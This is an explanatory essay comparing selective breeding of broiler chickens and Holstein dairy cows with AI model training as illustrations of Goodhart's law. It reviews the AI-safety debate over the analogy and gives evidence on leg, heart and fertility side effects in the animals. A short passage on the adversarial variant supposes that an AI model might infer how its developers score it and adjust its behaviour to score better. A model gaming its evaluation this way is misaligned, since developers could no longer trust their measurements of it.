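# Broiler Chickens and High-Yield Dairy Cows as Goodhart's-Law Warnings for AI

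## What is Goodhart's law, and why do AI writers compare model training with animal breeding?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, breeders have selected broilers, the chickens raised for meat, for fast growth, and Holsteins, the black-and-white cows that dominate high-yield dairying, for milk yield. Both improved enormously in the chosen trait, but broilers developed leg and heart problems, and Holsteins became less fertile and less healthy. AI developers do something that looks similar when they pick a score that a computer can calculate, such as the share of programming problems a model solves, and train the model until the score goes up. Several writers on AI have looked to animal breeding for hints of what else might change in a model during training, and they disagree about whether those hints are worrying.

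### The terms

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they actually want. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for what a pupil has learned. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. The EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. The researchers then have a reason to split one paper into three or send flawed work to undemanding journals, so the count becomes a worse guide to good research. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse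 once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Artificial selection means choosing which animals become parents according to a trait the breeder wants. A farmer who hatches chicks only from the heaviest hens is selecting for body weight. But genes rarely affect only one trait. Genetic correlation is the degree to which inherited influences on one trait go with inherited influences on another. In chickens, genes that make hens heavier also tend to make their eggs larger, so after some generations the farmer will have bigger eggs as well as bigger hens, without having selected for egg size. This change in an unselected trait, caused by selection on a genetically correlated one, is called a correlated response. Bigger eggs may be welcome, but the same mechanism can also produce weak legs or a failure to get pregnant.

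Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. For example, a language model might write sixteen answers to an arithmetic problem, and a program checks the final number in each. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers like the correct ones more likely. It usually does this by gradient descent, which calculates the direction to change each weight to improve the score. Although the score covers only the final number, these changes may also affect how the model behaves on quite different tasks, much as selecting for heavy hens changes their eggs. People have to find out by experiment whether this happens, and how much.

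### Four ways for a proxy to fail

People use the phrase "Goodhart's law" for several mechanisms, and it matters which one they mean when they cite broiler chickens as an example. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In their model, every possible state of the world has a value on the true goal, G, and a value on the metric, M. The optimizer cannot observe G, so it keeps only the states in which M exceeds some threshold. They mention evolutionary selection as an important variation, in which the states that survive one round generate the candidates for the next. A breeding programme fits that description. They distinguish four variants of the Goodhart effect.

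The regressional variant needs nothing more than an imprecise measure. Suppose M = G + noise. Anyone who picks the cases with the highest M picks cases that are good and cases that were lucky, so the winners' true quality is predictably lower than their scores. If G and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, the size of the disappointment is easy to calculate:

expected lead in G = lead in M × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

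When the goal G and the error in its measure M have equal variances, a candidate who scores ten points above average on M is on average only five points better on G. Breeders constantly face this effect, because a cow with a record yield owes part of it to good feed and good luck, which her daughters do not inherit. No choice of measure eliminates the effect entirely, but it is fairly benign. In this simple model, selecting harder on M still increases G, though by less than the scores suggest.

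In extremal Goodhart, a more serious form, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, either because people had fitted a simple rule to a narrow range of cases or because different forces take over at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which depends on height in one way in the lower atmosphere and in another way above it, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up. The same could happen with poultry. In a farmyard flock, the heaviest chick may well be one of the healthiest, because sick chicks eat less, but that doesn't mean a bird several times heavier than any in the flock would be healthy.

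In the causal variant, the optimizer's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise a pupil's grade by overwriting it, without teaching the pupil anything. More subtly, a teacher can drill test-taking technique, which raises marks on two different tests but makes each a poorer predictor of the other.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with goals of its own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them. A chicken does not know what the breeder is measuring and cannot adjust its growth to match. An AI model that can infer how its developers score it might change its behavior to score better, so livestock are a mild test case in this respect.

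### Hens, dogs and pugs

The earliest well-known use of farm animals in this literature is *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which retells an episode from poultry research. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Breeders had for years bred from the individual hens that laid the most eggs, and egg production rose. But a hen can lay the most eggs either by producing them efficiently or by pecking her way to dominance at the expense of the hens around her, and selecting individuals favoured both. The resulting hens were so aggressive that farmers had to clip their beaks or cage them singly to stop them from pecking each other to death.

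Researchers then bred from the hens in the best groups instead of from the best individual hens. After six generations, average survival had risen from 160 days to 348, and egg mass per bird from 5.3 to 13.3 kilograms. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the selected line had died, compared with 54% of the control group and 89% of a commercial line raised with unclipped beaks.

Of the four variants, regressional Goodhart seems the closest fit, though this case is much less benign than usual because the error was heritable. The breeders wanted flock output but measured individual output, so selecting for the measure also selected for the gap between the two. That gap came from aggression, which daughters inherit, so it accumulated instead of disappearing in the next generation as a gap due to luck would have.

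One of Yudkowsky's readers questioned how far the hen story generalizes, arguing that the researchers had designed the experiment to bring out this effect and that hens are unusual in sharing very small cages. Breeders of cows, apples and wheat mostly ignore such group effects and still get higher yields year after year. This is a good objection about yield, but yields can rise while something else gets worse, as has happened with broilers and Holsteins. Another reader pointed out that the breeders could have kept eggs as the target and counted them by group, so the fault lay in how they applied the measure.

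The essay's lessons are for managers and users of evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that breed designs inside a computer, rather than for people training models in today's sense. Its example for managers is the energy company Enron, which dismissed the lowest-rated tenth of its staff each year and ended up with traders who gamed their numbers. Yudkowsky's general point was that when someone sets up a selection process, the character and strength of the resulting evolution depend on exactly how they set it up.

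The argument later moved to a comparison with natural selection. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, yet humans invented condoms. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares use this example in a main argument of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an optimizer can select very hard for one thing and produce a mind that wants something else. Animal breeding came back as a reply to this line of argument, this time as a hopeful comparison. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for machine learning, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately and evolution could not. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison, with a "different and much more tentative conclusion". If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a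 willingness to accept correction), he expected that those humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of the friendly ones carefully continued the breeding, he thought the programme might well keep working until abilities had gone very far beyond today's.

Christiano offers this as an intuition and says that he states most of his disagreements without argument. He is also warier of proxies than the comparison might suggest. In the same post, he agrees with Yudkowsky that developers probably can't build a reward function that he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about setups in which the reward function gets smarter alongside the model, as the careful breeders in his thought experiment improve alongside their animals. His hope therefore depends on breeders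 who keep looking at the whole animal, unlike breeders of broilers or Holsteins who chase records.

Unlike breeding, the natural-selection story also includes a change of environment. Humans evolved their desires as hunter-gatherers and then moved into a world with far more options, including condoms, while farm animals stay on the farm. If an AI model went from answering questions to having real power over its surroundings, nobody could have tested it in that position beforehand, and the good behavior of bred animals would offer little reassurance about how it would act.

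A user of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, asked for MIRI's answer to the breeding argument. Duncan Sabien, a writer on MIRI's staff, replied with his personal view. His main example was the tiger, which can be bright orange because its prey are bad at telling orange from green. The prey's eyesight determined which coats were selected, and it never penalized orange. Developers likewise select only on what their tests can detect. Sabien thought the problem was worse for AI than for dogs, because a dog breeder starts from a known animal and can change it only so much, whereas no one has much idea what constrains a neural network. He added that even ordinary breeding goes wrong, because people got the pugs and bulldogs they wanted but the dogs struggle to breathe.

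These two examples illustrate somewhat different problems. The selector cannot see the tiger's orange coat, so better monitoring would help. Any breeder can already hear the pug's breathing problems, which persist because they come with the flat face that buyers want. Fixing them requires giving up some of the flat face or selecting for breathing at the same time.

Sabien's questioner was unconvinced, arguing that although many different neural networks could pass any given test, gradient descent favours simple solutions. The questioner added that developers can supply billions of examples of what they want, and that nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. Sabien accepted that the bias toward simplicity is real but doubted that it is strong enough. The two nearly agreed that developers do not yet know which training data would produce the behaviour they want.

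The January 2026 LessWrong post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* is the fullest statement of the hopeful view, and its main example is dogs. It argues that people bred dogs to get along with people and that this worked rather well. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Most of the breeds that attack people unprompted were bred for aggression. The post also argues that gradient descent has advantages over a breeder, because it adjusts every weight on every example without waiting for a lucky mutation. It can also give a model a concept such as human welfare, which no one could write into a dog's genome.

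One reservation is that a superintelligence with the psychology of a dog might replace humanity with better owners. Another is that knowing what humans value is different from acting on it. Models also sometimes change character broadly after narrow training, which people typically do not, and the author takes this as a reason to study models directly and rely less on analogies of any kind.

The dog case is weaker evidence about Goodhart's law than it first looks. Breeders selected dogs for friendliness toward people, so the dogs' good nature shows that selection can hit its target. Broiler breeders hit their target too. Harmful side effects would show up in other traits, such as the pug's windpipe, which the post does not examine. That omission doesn't matter if the only question is whether training can produce a friendly model, but it means the post gives little guidance on what happens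 to a model's other traits when developers train hard for, say, coding scores.

### Livestock as a picture of humanity

When modern chickens appear in texts about AI and the future, they usually represent humans. *Evolution "failure mode"*, a 2019 LessWrong post by Yuxi Liu, starts from a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which uploads (computer copies of human minds) compete by outsourcing one mental function after another, until no one is left who has experiences. Liu thought chickens, especially broilers, were heading the same way. Featherless broilers save on air-conditioning in hot countries, and birds of a blind strain that arose by accident mind crowding less. Brainless chickens exist only as proposals and as an art project. Liu was describing a creature that loses whatever gives it no competitive advantage, which is a different problem from a model that scores well but behaves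 badly elsewhere.

*The Darwinian Honeymoon*, a 2026 essay, names broilers explicitly, including birds whose hearts, lungs and legs cannot support their weight. Its subject, however, is whether two centuries of human progress are good evidence that the future will go well. The argument is that a competitive process at first benefits whichever creatures it works through, because the cheapest way to expand is to give them what they want. On the essay's rough figures, the chicken's wild ancestor numbered perhaps tens of millions, and by 1700 there were perhaps a billion chickens, with food and shelter from their owners. Then antibiotics, vaccines and synthetic vitamin D made it possible to pack birds indoors, and the process that had favoured chickens no longer needed them to be well. (The author discloses that the facts come from a language model, with a second copy of the model as fact-checker,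 so the numbers deserve little weight. The argument doesn't depend on them much.)

Readers took *The Darwinian Honeymoon* as a prophecy that humans will end up like chickens, but its author denied this in a follow-up, *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*. The essay claims only that things would get better and better for the dominant species for a while even if something were about to displace it, so past improvement should reassure us less than it does. The follow-up presents this as an instance of Goodhart's law, in which the welfare of the dominant creatures rises with the growth of the whole system until the two diverge. That is a loose use of the term, because in a Goodhart effect somebody wants a goal and chooses a proxy for it, and no one in this story was raising chickens for the chickens' sake. One reader made a related complaint about the essay's line that the world optimized itself,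 arguing that humans did the optimizing, for particular things such as volume and taste, and ignored the rest. With that correction, the story looks much more like model training, though the essay does not make that comparison.

Dairy cows get even less attention. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an article in *The Atlantic*, the historian Harari (2018) wrote that people have bred docile cows that give enormous amounts of milk but are less agile, curious and resourceful than their wild ancestors. He argued that we are now producing tame humans who give enormous amounts of data. The comparison also appears in his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. *The Future's Bovine* (2018), in the *Dublin Review of Books*, counted it among the book's most alarming metaphors. The comparison is about people who use technology and doesn't involve the cow's fertility or health.

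Very few texts on AI discuss broilers, and the two clearest examples, Liu's and the honeymoon essay, are not about training. No text on AI appears to base an argument on what happened to the Holstein. Yudkowsky comes closest in his essay on the hens, where he remarks that milk output per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965 and has doubled again since. He gives this as an example of breeding that worked.

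## What did breeding for fast growth do to broiler chickens?

A broiler now reaches slaughter weight in five or six weeks, about half the time it needed in the 1950s. Breeding is only one possible reason, since farmers have also changed the feed, housing and medicines. Isolating the effect of breeding requires raising chickens with 1950s genes under modern conditions. This is possible because Canadian researchers have kept a few old flocks going for decades without selecting them for any trait.

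A team at the University of Alberta compared two of these flocks, one unselected since 1957 and the other since 1978, with the 2005 Ross 308, a commercial broiler. The team raised 180 chicks of each kind in the same sort of pen, on the same modern feed, for 56 days. At the end, the birds weighed on average 905 grams (1957), 1,808 grams (1978) and 4,202 grams (2005). In their fourth week, the 2005 birds gained 82 grams a day, more than five times the 15 grams gained by the 1957 birds.

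The team also reported a 50% fall in the feed needed per unit of weight gain, which seems slightly high. Up to six weeks of age, the 1957 birds used 2.88 grams of feed for each gram they gained and the 2005 birds used 1.67, a fall of 42%, and the 1957 birds wasted some of theirs. The feed also followed recommendations for the Ross 308 and may not have suited the older lines as well. But neither point changes the overall finding much. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites earlier estimates that genetics accounts for 85 to 90% of the improvement in broilers.

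Breeding changed the birds' shape as well as their size. At five weeks, the main breast muscle makes up about 9% of body mass in a line unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18% in a modern line, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. Many of the birds' leg and heart problems are related to that muscle.

### Legs

A leg bone lengthens at its growth plates, which are layers of cartilage near its ends. The cartilage cells multiply, blood vessels grow among them, minerals harden the cartilage, and bone gradually replaces it. Breeding has not made this process finish earlier. A chicken's skeleton still matures at 23 to 27 weeks, but a broiler weighs two kilograms at about five weeks.

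If cartilage forms faster than blood vessels and minerals can reach it, a soft plug remains at the top of the shinbone. Vets call this tibial dyschondroplasia, and in bad cases the bone weakens and bends. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* reports estimates of how many birds have it, ranging from 9.2% in an American experimental flock to 57% in a Danish study. Legs can also bow outward or inward, and sometimes a tendon slips out of place. Heavy loads cause tiny cracks in the immature cartilage of the thigh and shin, where bacteria from the bloodstream can settle and destroy the bone. In flocks with this infection, about 15% of birds fall ill, according to *Proximal femoral head transcriptome reveals novel candidate genes related to epiphysiolysis* (Peixoto, Savoldi and colleagues, 2019).

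The large breast moves the bird's centre of mass forward, which makes the bird less stable and walking harder. *Differences in hindlimb morphology of ducks and chickens* (Duggan, Hocking and colleagues, 2015) cites findings that the leg bones of fast-growing lines are more porous and less mineralised than those of slower-growing ones. In the paper's own tests, though, broiler shinbones were stiffer and took more force to break than those of laying hens of the same age. So the skeleton did respond to the extra weight, though often not enough.

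A heavy bird with sore legs moves less, which makes its legs worse because bones, muscles and joints need exercise to develop. Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026), in *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, describe this as a vicious circle. They also warn against blaming lameness on growth alone, because diet, infection and housing all affect whether a susceptible bird goes lame.

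### How many birds walk badly?

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey commissioned by the British government. Trained vets watched about 51,000 birds walk and scored each from 0 (completely normal) to 5 (unable to stand). The birds were 40 days old on average, about three days from slaughter, and came from 176 flocks belonging to five companies that together accounted for over half of UK production. Only 2.2% of birds scored 0. 27.6% scored 3 or worse, the range in which studies with painkillers suggest that birds can be in pain, and 3.3% could barely walk or could not stand.

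These figures are probably too low for British flocks of the time, because the companies had volunteered and had already culled some of the lame birds.

Most of the risk factors for poor walking were related to growth. Older birds walked worse, and so did birds that got fewer hours of darkness, during which chickens stop eating. Flocks walked better on whole wheat, which takes longer to digest, and on dusty, broken pellets, which are harder to eat quickly. Crowding mattered too, but breed had a large effect by comparison. Switching a flock entirely from one of the two main commercial breeds to the other would improve its average walking score by 0.24. To get the same gain from space alone, a farmer would have to reduce stocking density by 18.5 kilograms of chicken per square metre, from an average of 31.

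Management still made a large difference. In one company's flocks, only 8.5% of birds scored 3 or worse at the first visit, compared with 23 to 30% at the other four companies. But Knowles and colleagues expected most of the remedies they identified to slow growth and cut production.

The current prevalence of gait problems is uncertain. The newest flock surveys that Lisiecka and colleagues cite in their September 2026 review found moderate to severe gait problems in 24.6% of 5,900 birds (published in 2017) and in about 19% of 7,500 birds (2019). Lisiecka and colleagues advise against reading 27.6%, 24.6% and 19% as a steady improvement, since the surveys differ in breed, age and scoring. *Managing health issues in broilers* (2026) concludes that selection has reduced leg problems but that fast-growing broilers still walk poorly, and it calls for current data.

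### Hearts and lungs

More muscle needs more oxygen, so the heart has to push more blood through the lungs each minute. When the flow exceeds what the lungs' blood vessels can handle, pressure rises in the artery that supplies them. The right side of the heart pumps into that artery and thickens under the strain, and its valve may begin to leak. Blood then backs up in the veins and fluid collects in the abdomen, a condition called ascites.

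The Alberta experiment hints at how breeding leads to this. Heart weight followed the same curve relative to carcass weight in the 1957 and 2005 birds, so selection had not obviously made hearts smaller for a given size of bird. But along that curve the heart grows more slowly than the rest of the body, so a bird 4.6 times as heavy, the difference between 1957 and 2005, would have a heart only about three times as heavy.

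*The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (Kościów, Lisiecka and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026) describes an experiment in which heart scans showed the left pumping chamber narrowing by 22% at each beat in broilers with ascites, compared with 39% in unaffected broilers and 43% in Leghorns, an egg-laying breed. Some broilers that looked healthy already had leaking valves. Thin air makes ascites worse, and *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* describes it as the main problem linked to rapid growth at high altitude. It cites a comparison of two strains in which the strain that gained weight faster had more deaths from ascites.

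A strained heart can also cause sudden death syndrome, in which a bird that seemed well dies without this slow build-up of fluid. Breeders use low blood oxygen as a warning sign for both conditions.

These measurements explain how hearts fail, but they don't show what share of birds in ordinary flocks die this way. Kościów and colleagues also caution that fast growth does not always lead to heart failure.

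### Hungry parents

Broilers' parents carry the same genes for growth but must live long enough to breed. Growth and reproduction are negatively correlated in chickens. If the mothers eat as much as they like, they quickly become overweight, the ovarian follicles that should become eggs develop abnormally, and over time they lay fewer eggs. Farmers therefore ration their feed. Even so, a broiler mother lays only around 180 eggs a year, compared with about 320 for a commercial laying hen, according to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* (Noetzold and Zuidhof, 2025).

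Free feeding is also dangerous for the hens themselves. *Beyond the Chicken* (Flores-Santin and Burggren, 2021) describes an experiment in which broiler hens at least 49 weeks old ate freely for 70 days. They developed more heart damage, irregular heartbeats and high blood pressure than hens on rations.

Rationing can go too far, because hens need some fat to make yolk. Selection for lean meat, together with tighter rations, has cut the body fat of young broiler mothers from about 15% in the early 1990s to around 8% now. In some recent experiments, hens at the recommended weight laid fewer eggs than heavier ones, apparently because they had too little fat. Noetzold and Zuidhof expect more such problems if the birds keep getting leaner.

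Breeders could in principle produce a bird that grows fast for six weeks and then loses its appetite, but early and late appetite have a very high genetic correlation, so selecting for one also increases the other. Separating the two would mean giving up a great deal of broiler growth, according to *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* (Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by employees of Aviagen, the company behind the Ross 308. Crossing fast-growing fathers with slower-growing mothers is a partial solution, because the mothers can eat closer to their fill.

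### What the breeders did about it

The breeding companies reply that this largely describes their past. They began with traits that were easy to measure and highly heritable, and added health traits as their methods improved. By 2013, welfare traits made up 18 to 33% of the weighting in broiler companies' breeding goals. Aviagen has tested its breeding birds' blood oxygen since 1991, and it does not breed from any bird with a visible leg defect. Neeteson and colleagues report that ascites has fallen substantially in Canadian government figures because of both better breeding and better management.

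*Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines*, by Kapell, Hill and colleagues, has the best data on legs. Aviagen led the study, which follows nearly five million birds from three of the company's breeding lines from the mid-1980s to 2010. The ranges below show how the three lines differ. Hock burn is a skin ulcer that birds get from sitting on dirty litter.

| Disorder | Fall per year, in percentage points | Share of birds affected, 2007–2010 | Genetic correlation with body weight |
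|---|---|---|---|
| Deformed leg bones | 0.6 to 0.9 | 8.6 to 12.9% | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| Crooked toes | 1.2 to 2.3 (mainly first decade) | 0.6 to 2.6% | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| Tibial dyschondroplasia | 0.4 to 1.2 | 4.6 to 8.0% | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| Hock burn | 1.3 to 1.5 (mainly first decade) | 4.0 to 12.2% | 0.24 to 0.37 |

Over the same 25 years, body weight at selection kept rising by 34 to 39 grams a year. The last column helps explain how weight and leg health could both improve. A correlation of 1 would mean that the genes for weight and for bad legs always went together. At 0.2 they usually don't, so breeders can find heavy families with sound legs. In 1984, two geneticists predicted that programmes selecting for weight would at best keep leg defects from increasing. One of them, William Hill, is a co-author of the study that found otherwise.

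This is good evidence that fast growth did not have to cause the damage, but weaker evidence about the chickens on farms. Breeding flocks live in unusually clean conditions, and the company did not correct the trends for changes in feed and lighting. It also X-rayed only males that had already passed a leg inspection, which makes the dyschondroplasia figures look better. Even after 25 years of selection, roughly one breeding bird in ten still had deformed leg bones at five weeks.

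Figures from outside the company also show a decline, at least in severe cases. Canadian slaughterhouses condemned 4.8 of every 10,000 broilers for crooked legs in 1999 and 0.2 of every 10,000 in 2007.

### Slower-growing breeds

The other remedy is to give up some of the growth. *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* compared fast-growing and slower-growing birds at the same weight, 2.3 kilograms. The fast-growing birds had more crooked legs and more wooden breast, a disorder that hardens the breast muscle. Rates of tibial dyschondroplasia and infected leg bones did not differ significantly.

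Growth rate may not fully explain the muscle disorders. Kościów and colleagues describe a trial of 14 strains in which the two fastest-growing strains generally had the most wooden breast, but one of the slower strains had as much or more. They suspect that a large breast matters more than growth rate itself.

Slower-growing chickens cost more to raise mostly because they need more feed. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*, a 2018 modelling study, estimates that a bird taking 56 days to reach 2.2 kilograms, instead of the usual 34 or 35, would need 27% more feed energy because it has to keep itself alive for three more weeks. Pushing growth up to its apparent biological limit would save only 1.2 days and 8% of the feed energy, according to the same study. Breeders therefore have little to gain from still faster growth, but farmers would pay a lot to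 return to slower-growing birds.

### Who bears the cost

Some of these harms cost producers money, which gives companies a reason to breed against them whether or not they care about chickens. When a bird dies of ascites, the producer has paid for its feed and has nothing to sell. Slaughterhouses condemn carcasses, and wooden breast spoils the most valuable cut. According to Peixoto and colleagues, metabolic disorders cause the poultry industry larger losses than infections do.

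Other harms fall almost entirely on the birds. In the British survey, 24.3% of birds scored exactly 3, meaning they walked badly and may have been in pain, but most of them were days from slaughter and would be sold like the rest. The Canadian condemnation figures, at fewer than five birds in 10,000, exclude nearly all such birds. Whether their pain counts as a failure of the proxy depends on whose goal the proxy was meant to serve. Bad walking does cost producers some money, since flocks with worse gait tend to have more condemned carcasses, but many of the remedies reduce growth.

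The hunger of the parent birds is the clearest case. Rationing their food keeps them hungry, but it saves feed and produces more chicks, so a farmer who looked only at the accounts would have no reason to stop.

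## Why did breeding for milk make Holstein cows less fertile, and how was the decline reversed?

Since 1964, the University of Minnesota has kept two lines of Holsteins under the same management. It bred one without selecting for any trait. It bred the other with semen from commercial bulls with top milk production, according to *Selection Signature Analysis of Whole-Genome Sequences*. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line over the next 40 years. In the selected line, yield rose and fertility fell, both at an almost constant rate, as they did in American Holsteins generally. Nationally, the average cow gave 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004, but the 2004 cows took about 30 days longer to conceive.

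As in the Alberta broiler experiment, the animals shared the same conditions, so feeding and management can't explain the difference. Nobody was selecting for infertility, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the decline was a correlated response to selection for milk. The selected cattle are also more inbred, however, and inbreeding can reduce fertility by itself. A decline caused by inbreeding would still be a side effect of selection, but intense selection for almost any trait could have produced it.

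### How big a side effect should breeders have expected?

Geneticists can predict a correlated response from a few measurements. One is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to inherited additive genetic differences. Another is selection intensity, which is how far the chosen parents stand above the average, in standard deviations. An intensity of 2 means breeding from roughly the best 5% of animals. For cows selected on their own milk records, the formula is:

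delay per generation = selection intensity × √(heritability of milk yield) × √(heritability of fertility) × genetic correlation × standard deviation of time to conception

*Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) describes the index that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses to rank dairy cattle. The report gives heritabilities of 0.30 for milk yield and 0.04 for fertility, with an unfavourable genetic correlation of 0.35 between them. Its other figures imply that time to conception has a genetic standard deviation of about 11 days and a total standard deviation of about 56. With a selection intensity of 2, selecting for milk yield lengthens time to conception by 2 × 0.55 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 56, or about 4.3 days a generation.

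Breeding can worsen or improve fertility even though its heritability is only 0.04. Cows vary so much in how long they take to conceive that even the 4% of the variation that is genetic leaves sizeable differences between them, and the delays accumulate.

The same selection would add roughly 830 kg to yield, so the formula predicts that cows will take about 5 more days to conceive for every 1,000 kg of genetic gain in milk. If the whole national increase of 5,015 kg had been genetic, they would have needed about 26 more days. But some of the increase came from better feeding and management. Kadri, Sahana and colleagues (2014), in *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production*, cite an estimate that genetics accounted for more than half of it. The formula therefore predicts between 13 and 26 of the 30 days, which is decent agreement for such a simple calculation.

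The genetic correlation is the least certain input. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites an estimated correlation of only −0.18 between protein yield and the main US fertility measure. If the correlation with milk were that weak, the delay would be about 2.2 days a generation.

### Why milk and fertility conflict

The usual explanation is that breeding for milk leaves cows short of energy after calving. A cow's milk output peaks within weeks of calving, before her appetite has caught up, so she uses body fat to cover the difference. Farmers want her pregnant again soon afterwards, but cows that are short of energy tend to start ovulating later. Selection for yield favours cows that keep putting energy into milk even when they are short of it. The shortage can also cause illnesses such as ketosis, which can develop when a cow breaks down body fat faster than her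 liver can process it. Kadri and colleagues describe the energy explanation as "generally assumed", and their own study found an additional cause.

Researchers searched the genomes of 10,099 bulls from five breeds for regions linked to fertility. The strongest signal came from chromosome 12, where some Nordic Red bulls were missing a stretch of about 660,000 DNA letters containing four genes. Mice without one of these genes die as embryos, so they suspected that calves that inherited the deletion from both parents were dying before birth.

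If so, no living animal should have two copies, and the team found none among more than 4,400 Finnish and Swedish cattle. Inseminations should also fail more often when both parents might be carriers. Across about 3.2 million inseminations, the failure rate after 150 days was about 5 percentage points higher when both the bull and the cow's father carried the deletion than when the bull did not.

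A mutation this harmful would normally stay rare, but 13% of Danish, 23% of Swedish and 32% of Finnish Red cattle carried it. Animals with one copy are healthy, and the deletion is associated with higher yields of milk, fat and protein. Breeders who chose bulls for milk therefore kept choosing carriers without knowing it. Kadri and colleagues could not rule out that a neighbouring variant, inherited along with the deletion, causes the higher yields.

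The deletion explains only a small part of the fertility problem. Even where 32% of animals carry it, it would kill only about 2.6% of embryos under random mating. Holsteins don't have this deletion, although they have other lethal variants.

The conflict between milk yield and fertility is spread across much of the Holstein genome. Ma and colleagues compared DNA from the unselected line with DNA from modern cows and estimated that selection had affected about 40% of the genome. Across some 60,000 DNA markers, they also found a correlation of −0.27 between the markers' estimated effects on milk yield and on fertility. In the regions that selection had changed most, the correlation was −0.30 near known fertility genes and −0.21 away from them.

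Ma and colleagues take this as support for hitchhiking, in which selection for a useful variant also spreads harmful variants near it on the chromosome. The gap between −0.30 and −0.21 is modest, so I think it is weak evidence.

Still, the mechanism matters to breeders because chromosomes exchange pieces from one generation to the next. Breeders can eventually separate a milk variant from a harmful one nearby, but they can't separate the two effects of a single variant. One family of 160 half-sisters in the study already combined high milk production with higher pregnancy rates than the other modern cows.

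### Mastitis, lameness and length of life

The evidence on health is more mixed. Ma and colleagues note that selected Holsteins had higher veterinary bills, and they suspect weaker immunity. They found 67 immune genes in or near the genome regions that selection had changed, but they did not test how well the cows fought infection.

Mastitis, an infection of the udder, raises the number of immune cells in the milk. VanRaden and Seykora put the genetic correlation between milk yield and this cell count at 0.20. Selecting for milk alone should therefore make mastitis somewhat more common, though this correlation is weaker than the one between milk yield and fertility.

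The nearest figure they give for lameness is a correlation of −0.02, practically zero, between milk yield and a score for feet and legs. But the score rates how a cow is built, not whether she is lame, so the correlation is weak evidence for or against a link between milk yield and lameness.

Milk yield has a slightly favourable correlation, 0.13, with productive life, which measures how long a cow stays in the herd. This doesn't show that high-yielding cows are healthier, because farmers decide when a cow leaves and have a good reason to keep one that gives a lot of milk.

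### How breeders changed the target

Breeders rank cattle with a selection index, a weighted sum of several traits. The table groups the percentage weights that USDA (2025) lists for successive versions of the American index.

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Longevity and survival | Fertility | Low cell count | Smaller body and lower feed use | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
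| 1994 | 74 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2003 | 55 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| 2010 | 35 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 2025 | 39 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 25 | 9 |

The 1994 index had no direct measure of fertility at first, but it helped fertility by giving weight to productive life, or how long a cow stays in the herd. Cows that conceive easily tend to stay longer, and VanRaden and Seykora put the genetic correlation between fertility and productive life at 0.59. They also note that breeders may have given productive life less weight in practice than the index recommended.

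A direct measure of fertility, daughter pregnancy rate, was introduced in the US in 2003. It is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. In *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004) calculated it from the time between calving and conception, using breeding and calving dates. An increase of one percentage point corresponds to about four fewer days between calving and conception. The US could probably have acted sooner, since Sweden had selected for fertility since 1975.

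VanRaden and Seykora reported that bulls' scores on the previous index had no correlation with their daughters' pregnancy rate, so selecting on it should have kept fertility roughly constant. With the new measure included, they expected the 2003 version to improve fertility by one point a decade. In exchange, the index's correlation with milk yield fell from 0.68 to 0.58. By 2018, the index combined 36 individual traits, including resistance to six diseases.

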